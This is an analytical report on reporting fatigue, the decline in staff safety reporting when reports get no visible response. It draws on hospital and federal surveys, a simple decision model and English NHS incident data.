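# Reporting fatigue: what happens to safety reporting when reports get no visible response

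## Why people stop reporting when nothing seems to happen

Reporting fatigue is a decline in people's willingness to report problems after earlier reports brought no visible response. Hospitals, airlines, manufacturers, government agencies and AI developers rely on staff to report dangers that managers cannot see for themselves. Reporting fatigue can set in even where nobody has ever suffered for filing a report, because people have come to think that reporting is a waste of time. Much of the law on reporting deals instead with punishment, on the assumption that people keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking.

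From here on, a safety report means an account of an error, hazard, near miss or concern that a person submits to someone who could act on it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most safety reports concern equipment, procedures or people, but at an AI company they may also concern the product. A model-behaviour report is a safety report about something an AI model said or did, rather than about a person's misconduct. Reporting volume, the number of reports that arrive in a period, differs from the number of problems that occurred. If a hospital ward files half as many reports as last year, it may have become safer, or its nurses may have given up reporting.

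### From submission to reply

Suppose a nurse reaches for a vial, notices that it holds the wrong drug, and sees that two vials with nearly identical labels are stored side by side. Nobody is harmed, but she spends ten minutes filling out and submitting a report. A manager or safety office triages the report by severity and assigns someone to investigate what happened and why. Someone with authority then decides how to respond. They might move the vials, accept the risk, or conclude that there is no problem. Finally, the nurse may get a reply.

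Feedback is anything the nurse hears after she submits the form, whether about receipt, progress, findings or action. An acknowledgement confirms only receipt. Closure is a recorded decision on the report (fixed, accepted, rejected, could not be reproduced) that someone communicates to her. Inaction means nothing changes, whether or not she gets a reply. Feedback and action can each happen without the other. The pharmacy may separate the vials and never tell her, or she may get a courteous letter while the vials stay where they are.

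In many hospitals, staff don't learn what happens to a report after they submit it. "We hit a send button and I never hear about it again," a bedside nurse says in *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions. Another nurse there knew that the manager sometimes followed up, but could only guess who else read the reports. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, which covers South African public hospitals, a junior doctor said that a few cases go to a patient safety group whose meetings are attended mostly by senior doctors, so the people who fill in the forms are not there when others discuss them. Even reporters who get a reply may learn nothing from it. Some maternity staff in *Beyond the report* complained of stock answers such as "we are recruiting", and a midwife who often wrote recommendations on the form could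 not recall a response to any of them.

Part of the explanation may be historical. According to Nuckols (2011), in *Incident Reporting*, risk managers in American hospitals developed reporting systems more than 40 years ago to spot injuries that might lead to litigation and to reduce the number of patients harmed. A system can spot those injuries without anyone replying to the staff who report them.

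Hospital staff often name lack of feedback as a reason for not reporting, and some describe how reporting drops off as a result. A physician in the two-division study who was badly shaken by an event reported it, heard nothing, and said this was probably why they had not used the system again. A manager in *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* predicted that if reports do not lead to improvements, "the next time we will not report". These are people's accounts of their own motives, which the interviewers did not check against report counts.

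In this report, "reporting fatigue" means that people stop reporting because nothing seems to happen when they do. The phrase can also mean weariness with paperwork or, as in *Seafarer Fatigue*, a study of ferry crews, telling a superior that one is tired. Weariness with paperwork is easily mistaken for the kind of fatigue discussed here, and the two can occur together. The emergency nurses in *Barriers, enablers, and opportunities for organisational follow-up of workplace violence* found their reporting software so difficult that, in one nurse's words, "we don't bother". They also saw little value in reporting violent patients when no action seemed to follow. A shorter form would help only with the first problem.

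### Futility and fear

People can stop reporting because they believe it will change nothing (futility) or because they believe it will bring discipline, blame or career damage (fear of punishment). The lack of reports looks the same in both cases, so an organisation that wants more reports has to find out which belief it faces.

Pinder and Harlos (2001), in *Employee silence*, drew a similar distinction while trying to explain why some mistreated employees go quiet and how some later break their silence. Psych Safety's *Employee Silence* summarises their definition of silence as withholding one's real view from people who seem able to change things, so an employee who complains only to her family is still silent. Pinder and Harlos call this silence quiescence when the employee knows that something is wrong but deliberately and uncomfortably holds back, typically out of fear. They call it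 acquiescence when she is resigned and no longer expects that speaking could change anything. They were studying injustice at work, so applying these terms to safety reports is an extension, though a natural one. A credible promise of protection may bring a quiescent employee to speak, since she already has a complaint to make, but it doesn't address an acquiescent employee's belief that speaking is futile.

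Fear can turn into detachment. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* quotes a man in information systems who raised a concern about some policies and was told that he should shut up and was becoming a troublemaker. He let the matter drop out of fear for his job. But he also described going into a "detached mode" and becoming a yes man, and such detachment may well outlast the threat that caused it.

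The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal agency that protects the civil service from improper personnel practices, has measured how common both motives are. Congress had outlawed reprisals against federal whistleblowers in 1978, and the Board wanted to know whether employees now came forward. Its *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares surveys from 1980 and 1983. *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) uses a 1992 survey, and *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) uses one from 2010. Respondents could give more than one reason.

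| Survey | Who answered | Nothing would be done | Fear of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, 14 agencies | Witnesses who did not report | 53% | 20% |
| 1983, same 14 agencies | Witnesses who did not report | 53% | 37% |
| 1983, whole executive branch | Witnesses who did not report | 61% | 34% |
| 1992 | Witnesses who did not report | 59% | 33% |
| 2010 | All respondents, about an imagined case | 54% | 37% (suspension, demotion or firing) |

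Futility is the most common reason in every row. In 1992, 59 percent of the witnesses who stayed silent thought that nothing *would* be done and only 10 percent thought that nothing *could* be done, so far more of them doubted their superiors' willingness to act than their ability to.

In the 14 agencies, 70 percent of witnesses stayed silent in 1980 and 69 percent in 1983, although the legal protection was in force throughout. Fear rose between the two surveys, so the law had not removed it, and the figures cannot show whether a sense of futility would have kept witnesses silent if they had not been afraid. The 1983 figures also hint that fear mattered a good deal. Witnesses with 30 or more years of service, many of whom could have retired, reported 42 percent of the time, while no group with less service reported more than 31 percent of the time.

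In the 1992 results, half of all witnesses reported, up from 30 percent in 1983. Those who stayed silent cited futility almost as often as in 1983. But because a smaller share of witnesses stayed silent, those who kept quiet and cited futility fell from about 43 percent of all witnesses to at most 30 percent.

The 2011 report needs a correction. In it, the Board concluded that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to employees than any fear of unpleasant consequences. In one supporting chart, 90 percent of respondents rated correction of the problem as important and only 62 percent rated protection from reprisal as important, but the second figure is almost certainly an error. In the appendix, the answers on reprisal add up to just 76.9 percent, with an implausible 2.5 percent for "somewhat important", compared with 23.8 percent in 1992. Adding the missing answers to that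 category would raise the 62 percent to about 85 percent. Slightly more people rated protection from reprisal "very important" than correction of the problem (59.3 percent against 57.4). On the Board's other question, which supplies the last row of the table, futility still comes out ahead, but the report as a whole makes the gap look wider than it was.

None of these surveys measured reporting fatigue directly. The Board asked about fraud, waste and abuse, and few witnesses named a danger to health or safety as the most serious thing they had seen. The published reasons also don't distinguish people who had reported before and heard nothing from people who had never tried. The surveys therefore show that a belief in the futility of reporting is common, but not how much of that belief came from earlier reports going unanswered.

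### A rule for when to report

The two motives fit into one simple rule. A person reports if

pB > c + qL

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the report leads to action, B is what that action is worth to her, c is the effort of reporting, q is the chance of punishment, and L is the harm the punishment would do her. The lowest p at which reporting is worthwhile is (c + qL)/B.

In this rule, getting no response to reports lowers p, while clumsy software raises c. Legal protection lowers q, as does a just culture, meaning a policy of punishing recklessness but not honest mistakes that people report. A serious danger raises B, which may be why 78 percent of the 1992 witnesses who saw a threat to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35 percent of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit.

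Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 55, c is 15 and qL is 5. The threshold for p is then 20/55, or 0.364. The nurse starts out as if she had seen two of four earlier reports lead to action, so p is 2/4. She counts every unanswered report as one more failure, so after n of them p is 2/(4 + n). Removing fear sets qL to zero and lowers the threshold to 15/55, or 0.273.

| Unanswered reports so far | Belief p | Reports again, with fear (0.364)? | Reports again, without fear (0.273)? |
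|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.400 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.333 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.286 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.250 | No | No |

She stops after two reports if she is afraid and after four if she is not. Protection makes her stop later but cannot keep her reporting indefinitely, because the threshold never falls below c/B, while her belief keeps falling towards zero as long as she gets no response. An easier form also only delays her stopping. If c drops to 6 and she is not afraid, she stops after fifteen reports.

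If her second report instead leads to a change she can see, her belief returns to one half. Even with fear in place, she then sends three more reports without a visible response before stopping, for a total of five. In this example, one visible result keeps her reporting slightly longer than removing fear would, but that ranking depends on the numbers. If qL were 20, the threshold would be 0.636 and she would never send a first report. Fear that strong has to be reduced before visible results can affect her reporting.

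Her belief may also depend on what happens to her colleagues' reports. The Merit Systems Protection Board warned in 2011 that employees who see managers dismiss a colleague may decide that reporting is not worth the trouble. Under the rule, a newcomer who listens to disappointed colleagues could start below the threshold. The Board also advised agencies to tell a reporter whose suspicion turns out to be wrong that managers took the allegation seriously, why they found no wrongdoing, and that coming forward was right. If privacy law or a criminal case rules out details, the reporter should at least learn that action followed. An explained rejection still disappoints the reporter, but it shows that somebody read the report, so it should lower p less than silence does.

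All of this assumes that the reporter takes silence to mean inaction, and she may be wrong. Suppose that half of all reports lead to action, and that managers tell the reporter about half of those actions. Out of four reports, two lead to action and she hears about one. Of the three she hears nothing about, one still led to action. A careful reporter would therefore estimate a one-in-three chance that an unanswered report led to action, not zero as in the example above. If managers never told reporters about any action, silence would carry no information and her belief should not change.

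Real reporters seem less forgiving. Some health professionals in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* suspected that nobody analysed their reports. The study coded inaction and silence separately, with 19 comments that reports rarely lead to change and 12 that reporters receive no feedback, but staff on the ward may not be able to tell the two apart. Knowing that a report helped may also be part of what people want from reporting. One nurse in the two-division study said that, having given up ten minutes, she would like to know that it was at least helping. For someone like her, silence lowers B as well as p, so she could stop reporting even if the hospital fixed every hazard she reported without telling her.

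## Hospital surveys that rank the barriers to reporting

Surveys of hospital staff address reporting fatigue a little more directly than the federal surveys do, because many of them include questions specifically about feedback.

Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals between November 2001 and June 2003. About 71 percent of the doctors and 73 percent of the nurses they invited took part. The anonymous questionnaire listed 19 possible reasons for not reporting, and respondents rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Evans and colleagues reduced the answers to "agree" and "not agree" and published the statements in order of doctors' agreement. The percentages who agreed appear below, sorted by subject instead.

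| Subject | Statement (shortened) | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | I never get feedback on what action is taken | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| Response | I see no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| Response | Reporting is unlikely to lead to system changes | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Effort | The form takes too long | 54.2 | 44.1 |
| Effort | I forget when the ward is busy | 47.3 | 48.1 |
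| Effort | The form is too complicated | 31.9 | 35.0 |
| What to report, and who should | The incident was too trivial | 51.2 | 41.2 |
| What to report, and who should | I don't know whose responsibility it is | 37.9 | 10.8 |
| What to report, and who should | Discussing it with the person involved is enough | 24.9 | 11.5 |
| What to report, and who should | Other people's mistakes are not mine to report | 17.2 | 16.4 |
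| Exposure and blame | Junior staff are often blamed unfairly | 31.0 | 25.6 |
| Exposure and blame | I wonder who else sees what I disclose | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| Exposure and blame | I doubt that the form stays anonymous | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Exposure and blame | My co-workers may be unsupportive | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| Exposure and blame | They would track me down anyway | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| Exposure and blame | I don't want the case discussed in meetings | 7.2 | 15.5 |
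| Punishment | I am worried about litigation | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| Punishment | I don't want to get into trouble | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Punishment | I am worried about disciplinary action | 8.3 | 18.1 |

Lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting in both professions. Among doctors, the length of the form was close behind, and about seven times as many doctors cited lack of feedback as worried about discipline.

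Lack of feedback is hard to compare with fear because the table has one statement about feedback and nine about exposure, blame and punishment, and Evans and colleagues did not publish how many people agreed with at least one of the nine. The table does show that more people lacked feedback than feared punishment. The percentages for the three punishment statements add up to 57.3 for nurses, so at most 57.3 percent of nurses agreed with any of them, while 61.8 percent said they never got feedback. For doctors, the figures are at most 39.6 percent and 57.7 percent. Adding the six statements on exposure and blame raises the maximum to 100 percent, so the table cannot show whether lack of feedback was more common than all these fears combined.

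Lack of feedback is also a separate complaint from futility. Twice as many people said they never heard back as thought reporting was unlikely to lead to changes. At least half of those who never heard back therefore did not agree that reporting was futile, although some may have been unsure, because the published figures combine neutral answers with disagreement.

Almost two thirds of respondents to the survey by Evans and colleagues agreed with the sentence "I never get any feedback on what action is taken". Evans and colleagues wrote that these respondents believed lack of feedback was the greatest deterrent to reporting, but respondents did not pick a greatest deterrent. A nurse who reports every incident and never hears back could also agree with the sentence.

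### Surveys elsewhere

Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues (2021), in *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, asked 208 nurses, physicians and pharmacists what kept them from reporting medication errors. Lack of feedback again came first, at 31.3 percent, but it was effectively tied with long and complex forms, at 30.3 percent, a difference of two people. Fear of punishment followed at 18.8 percent. The published response rate of 96.7 percent leaves out 255 people who refused when the researchers approached them. Counting them, 44 percent took part, so the sample is weaker than the published rate suggests. Although respondents had a median of eight years in practice, only 21.2 percent said they had ever been involved in a medication error. Some were probably guarding their answers, and they may also have played down their fear of punishment.

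Garbutt, Waterman and colleagues surveyed 1,082 US physicians for *Lost Opportunities* and found that most were willing to share what they knew about errors. According to *Physicians want to learn from medical mistakes*, a US government summary of the survey, 85 percent said they would be more willing to report formally if they had evidence that the information would lead to system improvements, and 84 percent if they were assured that it would not lead to punishment. The most popular change, at 88 percent, was keeping the information confidential and out of lawsuits. Hoffman, in *Physician Attitudes Toward Reporting Errors*, describes the 85 percent as wanting feedback and leaves out the 84 percent, which makes feedback seem more important relative to fear of punishment than it was. Hoffman also reports that 45 percent did not know whether their hospital had a system for improving patient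 safety, which is a more basic problem than unanswered reports.

Fear did rank first among the barriers in Jordan. For *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, Oweidat, Al-Mugheed and colleagues (2023) gave the South Australian questionnaire to 308 nurses in 15 hospitals. The paper's percentages do not match its counts, so the Jordanian figures below are calculated from the counts, with "agree" and "strongly agree" combined.

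| Statement (shortened) | Nurses, South Australia | Nurses, Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback on what action is taken | 62% | 47% |
| Reporting is unlikely to lead to system changes | 30% | 49% |
| The form takes too long | 44% | 44% |
| I don't know whose responsibility it is | 11% | 46% |
| I am worried about litigation | 21% | 45% |
| I don't want to get into trouble | 19% | 52% |
| I am worried about disciplinary action | 18% | 59% |

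Feedback ranks eleventh of the 19 statements in the Jordanian survey. But apart from discipline, every statement drew agreement from 43 to 52 percent of the nurses, so most of the ranking rests on small differences. The ranking also depends on which answers count as agreement. If only "strongly agree" counts, feedback rises to second with 37 nurses, and discipline falls well below it with 27.

*Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* (Turyahabwe, Mwesigwa and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 158 health workers at Mbarara Regional Referral Hospital in Uganda. Of the six barriers listed, fear of punishment by the administration drew the most agreement overall, with 65.2 percent agreeing and another 21.5 percent strongly agreeing. But it had the smallest share of respondents who strongly agreed, while lack of knowledge about incidents had the largest,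 at 52.5 percent.

Lack of feedback could not have ranked first in Mbarara because it was not among the six barriers. The hospital also had no formal reporting structure, so there were no report forms that could go unanswered. In a separate list of things that might encourage reporting, 61 percent agreed that communication with an emphasis on feedback would help, compared with 86 percent for corrective action on reported incidents. At least in Mbarara, staff seem to have cared more about corrective action than about feedback.

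### What the reviews count

Single surveys disagree, so a count across many of them might show which result is typical. In *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017) counted 748 mentions of barriers in 110 articles. Fear of adverse consequences had 161 mentions, more than any other category. Lack of feedback and communication accounted for 26 of the 76 mentions in the organisational factors category.

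Much of this gap comes from how the review sorts its barriers. Archer and colleagues put 53 mentions of a negative attitude to reporting, or of the low value people place on it, under the characteristics of individual staff, although they note that these attitudes typically came from a belief that reporting brings no improvement. Poor organisational learning, poor use of data and poor management response account for another 19 mentions. Adding all of these to feedback gives 98 mentions, about three-fifths of 161 rather than a sixth. The review also counted a barrier every time an article mentioned it, so a questionnaire with many statements about fear and only one about feedback could add several mentions to fear and one to feedback. Archer and colleagues call the count crude and accept that it may reflect what researchers chose to study. Among the factors that encourage reporting, feedback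 had the most mentions of any single item, with 29, compared with 22 for a non-punitive policy.

Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 studies published from 2019 to 2024. Fear of reporting is the first of their five themes, and feedback has no theme of its own. Their table of findings lists some kind of fear or sanction in 13 studies and missing feedback in six. Five of those six describe missing feedback as a barrier, and in the other it comes up in nurses' accounts of near misses. One of the six is a Jordanian study that seems to share its data with Oweidat and colleagues, so it should not count as a second confirmation that fear is the top barrier in Jordan.

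### Why the rankings differ

Differences in wording explain part of the disagreement, most obviously in Uganda. Neither wording nor profession can explain the gap between South Australia and Jordan, because nurses in both places answered the same statements. Profession does matter within a country. South Australian nurses were about twice as likely as doctors to worry about discipline (18.1 percent against 8.3 percent), though the two groups worried equally about litigation.

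Region does not explain the pattern either. Lack of feedback ranked narrowly first in Kuwait, and it was among the highest barriers in a survey of 11 Palestinian hospitals that Smit and Peddle include, alongside blame and lack of support from supervisors. Ward and Mangion adapted the South Australian questionnaire for *Nurses' attitudes and barriers to incident reporting in Malta's acute general hospital*. The barriers that Smit and Peddle take from that study are missing feedback, the low value of near-miss reports and doubt that reporting leads to change.

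A more promising explanation is that some staff face more punishment than others. The South Australian system gave reporters statutory immunity and had been running in each hospital for at least five years when Evans and colleagues did their survey. Because the law had already reduced one source of fear, other complaints would move up the list. None of these surveys compared staff's answers with disciplinary records, so this explanation remains a guess. Staff may also fear more punishment than they see. In a Saudi cancer setting that Smit and Peddle include, 55 percent of nurses worried about disciplinary action, but only 25 percent said that colleagues blamed people who made errors. This is only a hint, because blame from colleagues is different from formal discipline.

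The barriers staff mention also depend on how they are asked. In March 2002, while the South Australian survey was under way, several of the same researchers ran five focus groups with 14 doctors and 19 nurses from public hospitals in Adelaide. Fear is much more prominent in the resulting paper, *Attitudes of doctors and nurses towards incident reporting* (Kingston, Evans and colleagues, 2004). Nurses spoke of black marks on their work records and threats to their jobs, and one senior nurse said she felt "a little frightened that I'd get blamed for it". Doctors worried about lawsuits and coroners' inquests, and saw no guaranteed legal protection in the process. Kingston and colleagues recommended teaching staff about the legal protection they already had, which had evidently not reassured everyone. Both groups also complained about poor feedback.

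Focus groups may overstate fear, because people who volunteer for them may hold stronger views than their colleagues and one frightened speaker can influence the others. But the questionnaire may have understated it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might have given socially acceptable answers for fear of being identified, even though the survey was anonymous. Respondents may have found it easier to report a lack of feedback than to admit they were afraid.

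### Whether a named barrier lowers reporting

A person can agree that something is a barrier and still report. A nurse who gets no response to her reports may have less hope that anyone will act on them, but still enough to keep reporting. A survey that asks only whether she dislikes the silence doesn't measure how close she is to stopping.

The South Australian results show that the share of staff who agree with a barrier can be a poor measure of how much it deters reporting. Nurses were at least as likely as doctors to complain of missing feedback and more likely to fear discipline, yet 89 percent of nurses had completed an incident report at some time, compared with 65 percent of doctors. Doctors exceeded nurses by the widest margin on "I don't know whose responsibility it is", which 38 percent of doctors and 11 percent of nurses endorsed. This was only the fifth most common complaint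 among doctors, but it fits the difference in reporting far better than missing feedback does. The focus group comments are consistent with this. A registrar told Kingston and colleagues that "it just doesn't occur to me" to make a report, and several doctors preferred to deal with incidents among themselves.

Fear can also make people report. "You do [complete an incident report] to cover yourself", said a junior nurse in Adelaide. Archer and colleagues found 13 mentions of fear encouraging reporting and 12 findings that it made no difference. Someone who expects to be blamed for staying silent has a reason to report that doesn't depend on feedback, and might keep reporting for years without getting a response. This may partly explain why the more fearful profession in South Australia also reported more.

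Only people who have already filed reports can develop reporting fatigue, and about a third of the South Australian doctors had never completed one. Any of them who agreed that they never got feedback must have been relying on what colleagues told them, or guessing. Fatigue also cannot explain why only 58 percent of senior doctors had ever completed a report, compared with 85 percent of junior doctors, because a senior doctor who had given up would still have completed one at some point. One result among nurses looks more like fatigue. Of those with more than five years' experience, 52.5 percent saw no point in reporting near misses, compared with 44.0 percent of those with less. The more experienced nurses may have learned this from unanswered reports, or they may have become more confident in judging which near misses matter.

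Turyahabwe and colleagues tried to test whether barriers were associated with reporting in Uganda and concluded that there was no significant association (p = 0.669), but they appear to have misread their test. Their figures match a Bartlett test on six statements, which checks whether the answers to those statements correlate with one another. That test does not include any measure of reporting, so it cannot show whether staff who feared punishment reported less.

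The Ethiopian study in Smit and Peddle's review comes closer to showing whether feedback affects reporting. Among 334 health professionals in four public hospitals, feedback on errors was associated with more reporting, as were open communication and management support. But the researchers surveyed people only once and relied on their own accounts of their reporting. Feedback may have led people to report more, but people who report more also have more chances to receive feedback. Later trials, in which hospitals started replying to reporters, provide better evidence of which came first.

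Of this work, interviews with nine South Korean nurses, also in Smit and Peddle's review, come closest to describing fatigue. Nurses who had entered detailed near-miss reports and received no follow-up came to feel that such reporting was meaningless. That sequence fits reporting fatigue, but the evidence comes from very few people's recollections.

### Lack of feedback without fear

In the South Australian survey, some doctors certainly, and many nurses very probably, complained of missing feedback without admitting to a fear of punishment. This matters because removing fear might be enough if missing feedback discouraged only people who were also afraid. The published surveys give totals for each statement and do not show which people agreed with both, but the South Australian totals allow a minimum to be calculated. At most 39.6 percent of doctors agreed with any of the three statements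 on punishment, so at least 18 percent reported a lack of feedback without agreeing with any of them. If the same doctors tended to agree with all three, which seems likely, this minimum rises towards 37 percent. For nurses, the minimum is between 4 and 41 percent, depending on the same overlap.

Fear and missing feedback are much harder to separate as features of a workplace. All six studies in Smit and Peddle's table that mention missing feedback also mention some form of fear. Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, found both in one American surgical centre, where 67 percent of 39 surgeons felt that a report writes up the person and not the problem, and 64 percent said they did not hear about changes made in response. Managers who blame people may also fail to reply to reports, and silence can itself be a little alarming to staff. A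 nurse who hears nothing for a month may wonder whether anyone read her report, or whether someone is deciding what to do about her.

Staff who get no feedback do not always conclude that reporting is futile. In the same small survey, 72 percent of the surgeons believed that supervisors act on safety concerns, so at least 14 of the 39 must have believed this while also saying that nobody told them about the action taken. Senior surgeons were more likely than trainees to believe that supervisors act (83 percent against 53), perhaps because they are closer to the people who make the changes. Only about a third of the surgeons invited took part, and the survey did not track who went on reporting. But their answers fit the South Australian finding that many staff who never hear back do not call reporting useless. A hospital that wants to know which of its staff do consider it useless would have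 to ask about that separately from missing feedback.

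## The English National Health Service: many reports, uneven answers

The English National Health Service (NHS) is a good place to check whether people soon stop reporting when nobody answers, because it counts safety reports nationally and asks its staff each year about feedback. If they do, a health service that often leaves its staff without answers should receive fewer reports each year.

### A growing national count

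Staff normally file a report in their trust's software. A trust is the NHS body that employs them and runs, for example, a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. The software passes the record to a national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). Patients and the public can also submit records. Trusts largely choose what to record, although they must report some deaths and cases of severe harm.

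LFPSE gradually replaced the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), to which trusts had to upload their records by hand. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026), the median incident took 18 to 32 days to reach the NRLS in most months, whereas at least half of incidents now reach LFPSE on the day they happen. The new system gets reports to national officials faster, but it doesn't give reporters a reply, and NHS England's published counts don't include replies.

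The monthly counts in the transition report add up to 2.34 million incidents in 2021, 2.57 million in 2022, 2.79 million in 2023 and 3.02 million in 2024. NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26 (July, August, September 2025)*, *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026) and *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) together record 2.44 million incidents over nine months, a pace of about 3.3 million a year.

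Double counting may explain some of this growth in 2023 and 2024, because most organisations kept sending records to the old system after they joined the new one. Comparing the second half of 2021, when almost nobody used LFPSE, with the second half of 2024, when everybody did, avoids this problem and still shows a 29 percent rise. By the second half of 2025 the count had risen by another 7 to 9 percent, depending on how records that name no organisation are treated. NHS England thinks the growth likely reflects a better recording culture rather than more danger. The totals are also not adjusted for the number of patients the NHS treated.

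Volume has therefore not collapsed. But a national total can rise while some reporters give up, provided that others report more.

### Four years of flat survey answers

In autumn 2025, 751,088 trust staff, 49 percent of those invited, answered the latest NHS Staff Survey (2026). The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement about errors, near misses and incidents. The last row gives the percentage who had seen one.

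| Statement (shortened) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We get feedback about changes made in response to reports | 59.9 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| My organisation acts to stop reported errors happening again | 67.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| My organisation treats staff involved in an error fairly | 58.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| My organisation encourages us to report | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
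| I saw an error in the last month that could have hurt someone | 33.7 | 33.5 | 33.6 | 33.7 |

No row changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, while the number of recorded incidents rose by at least a quarter between the second half of 2022 and the second half of 2025. Better feedback can hardly explain that growth, which continued even though about four in ten staff did not agree that they get feedback.

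The survey's national briefing gives no figure for how many of the people who saw an error reported it or knew that a colleague had. A rough comparison suggests that many errors could go unreported. If a third of the 1.5 million staff invited to take the survey saw an error in a given month, that is about half a million people, while trusts record about 250,000 patient safety incidents a month. The difference doesn't measure the number of missing reports, because several people may witness one incident and some errors endanger only staff.

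The 61 percent probably overstates how many reporters get a reply. The statement concerns feedback about changes in general, so a nurse who reads about changes in a newsletter can agree with it even if nobody answered her own reports. Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reviewed 19 studies of how the English NHS handled incidents before a recent change of policy. In one of them, Bovis and colleagues surveyed 267 staff in five hospitals, and only 28 percent of those who had filed a report said they had received feedback. A third felt that the main problem had been resolved, and 60 percent had noticed similar incidents happening again. The hospitals and the year differ from those in the Staff Survey, but a gap this large suggests that the wording matters. The wording may also be why the NHS figure looks so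 much better than the one from South Australia, where a similar share of staff said they *never* got feedback on action.

Whether futility or fear is more common in the Staff Survey depends on the question. On errors, 41 percent did not agree that their organisation treats the people involved fairly, and 33 percent did not agree that it acts to prevent a repeat. On unsafe clinical practice, the order is reversed. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity that analysed the results, 29 percent could not say they would feel secure raising a concern, and about 45 percent were not confident that the organisation would address it. The charity finds it understandable that staff who cannot see their organisation acting may be less motivated to report, which is plausible, but the survey did not measure it.

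### Comparing trusts

A better test would be whether trusts with better feedback scores receive more reports. NHS England publishes a recording rate for most trusts, and Staff Survey results are available for each organisation, so a researcher could match the two. The national publications for these two sources don't include the comparison, and the result would be hard to interpret.

Recording rates are hard to interpret, mainly because they depend on more than staff's willingness to report. Among acute trusts, which run general hospitals, rates in early 2026 ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days (a bed day is one patient occupying a bed for one day). The highest rate was 202 in the previous quarter and 143 in the quarter before that. Real differences in safety or openness seem unlikely to change that fast, so some of the variation probably comes from how and when trusts record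 incidents.

Comparing types of trust doesn't help much either. In community trusts, 76 percent of staff agreed that their organisation acts on reported errors, compared with 55 percent in ambulance trusts, but their reporting rates are not comparable because NHS England calculates one per care contact and the other per ambulance contact. Mental health trusts have a higher top rate than acute trusts (273 against 124) and a slightly higher score for acting on errors (71 percent against 67), but this isn't clear evidence that action brings reports. Although both rates are based on bed days, mental health trusts treat many people outside hospital, and incidents involving those people can raise the rate without adding any bed days.

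Even a clear correlation between feedback and reporting would not show which came first, a limitation the Ethiopian survey shared. Following the same trusts for several years would be more informative, because it could show whether reporting rises after feedback improves.

### Staff who keep reporting anyway

Interviews help to explain how staff can keep reporting despite poor feedback. The midwife in *Beyond the report* who could not recall any response to her recommendations said she had filled in "quite a lot" of reports, so the lack of response had evidently not stopped her after the first few.

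Her maternity unit, in an English teaching hospital, gave staff reasons to report that did not depend on a reply. It had protocols, lists of events that should trigger a report, and procedures for being open with patients after harm. Staff also got some feedback through email alerts, meetings and safety briefings, though how much depended on their department and role. Staff said they lost track of earlier incidents when the unit recently changed its reporting software. The 14 clinicians still named visible results and constructive feedback as strong motivators. But they had volunteered to talk about reporting, and people who had given up on it may have been less likely to come forward.

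Archer and colleagues held mental health focus groups with 52 staff at a large trust for a study published in 2020, which Louch and colleagues include. Time, rather than feedback, was the biggest barrier to reporting. Most participants thought that a report needed so much detail that they should write it immediately, yet they also had to retype information that other record systems already held. They were frustrated by how little learning followed, and many believed that the main purpose of a report was to decide whom to blame, but they found local summaries of lessons useful.

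The effects of time and feedback are hard to separate here, because nurses may accept a twenty-minute form if they expect a fix but call it too long if they expect nothing to change. Either a shorter form or a better response could help those who expect nothing.

Focus group participants also said that the trust's difficulties in working with the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England, made staff less motivated to report. Even a manager who answered every report promptly might be unable to produce the outcome the reporter wanted, because it could depend on these outside bodies.

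### Collecting reports and learning from them

Carl Macrae, a safety researcher who co-wrote the rapid review, argued in 2016 that health care had put too much effort into gathering reports and too little into learning from them. Louch and colleagues quote the complaint that services "collect too much and do too little". On this view, increasing the number of reports is a poor goal and can make feedback worse, because each extra report takes time that staff could have spent investigating and answering the others.

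The average trust recorded about 41 incidents a day in early 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety office can act on and answer at most 20 reports a day, and that staff know roughly what share get an answer. At 40 reports a day, half get an answer. At 55, the share is 36 percent, the point at which the frightened nurse in the earlier example stops reporting. If everyone were like her, volume would settle at around 55 reports a day, because people would get discouraged and stop reporting above that level, while below it a larger share of reports would get answers and some people would start again once they heard this from colleagues.

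If the trust then removes the fear of punishment, the threshold falls to 27 percent and volume settles at about 73 reports a day. The trust receives a third more reports but answers the same number as before, so the share that go unanswered rises from 64 to 73 percent. In this example, poor feedback limits the number of reports without making it collapse, and a successful campaign against blame reduces the share of reports that get an answer.

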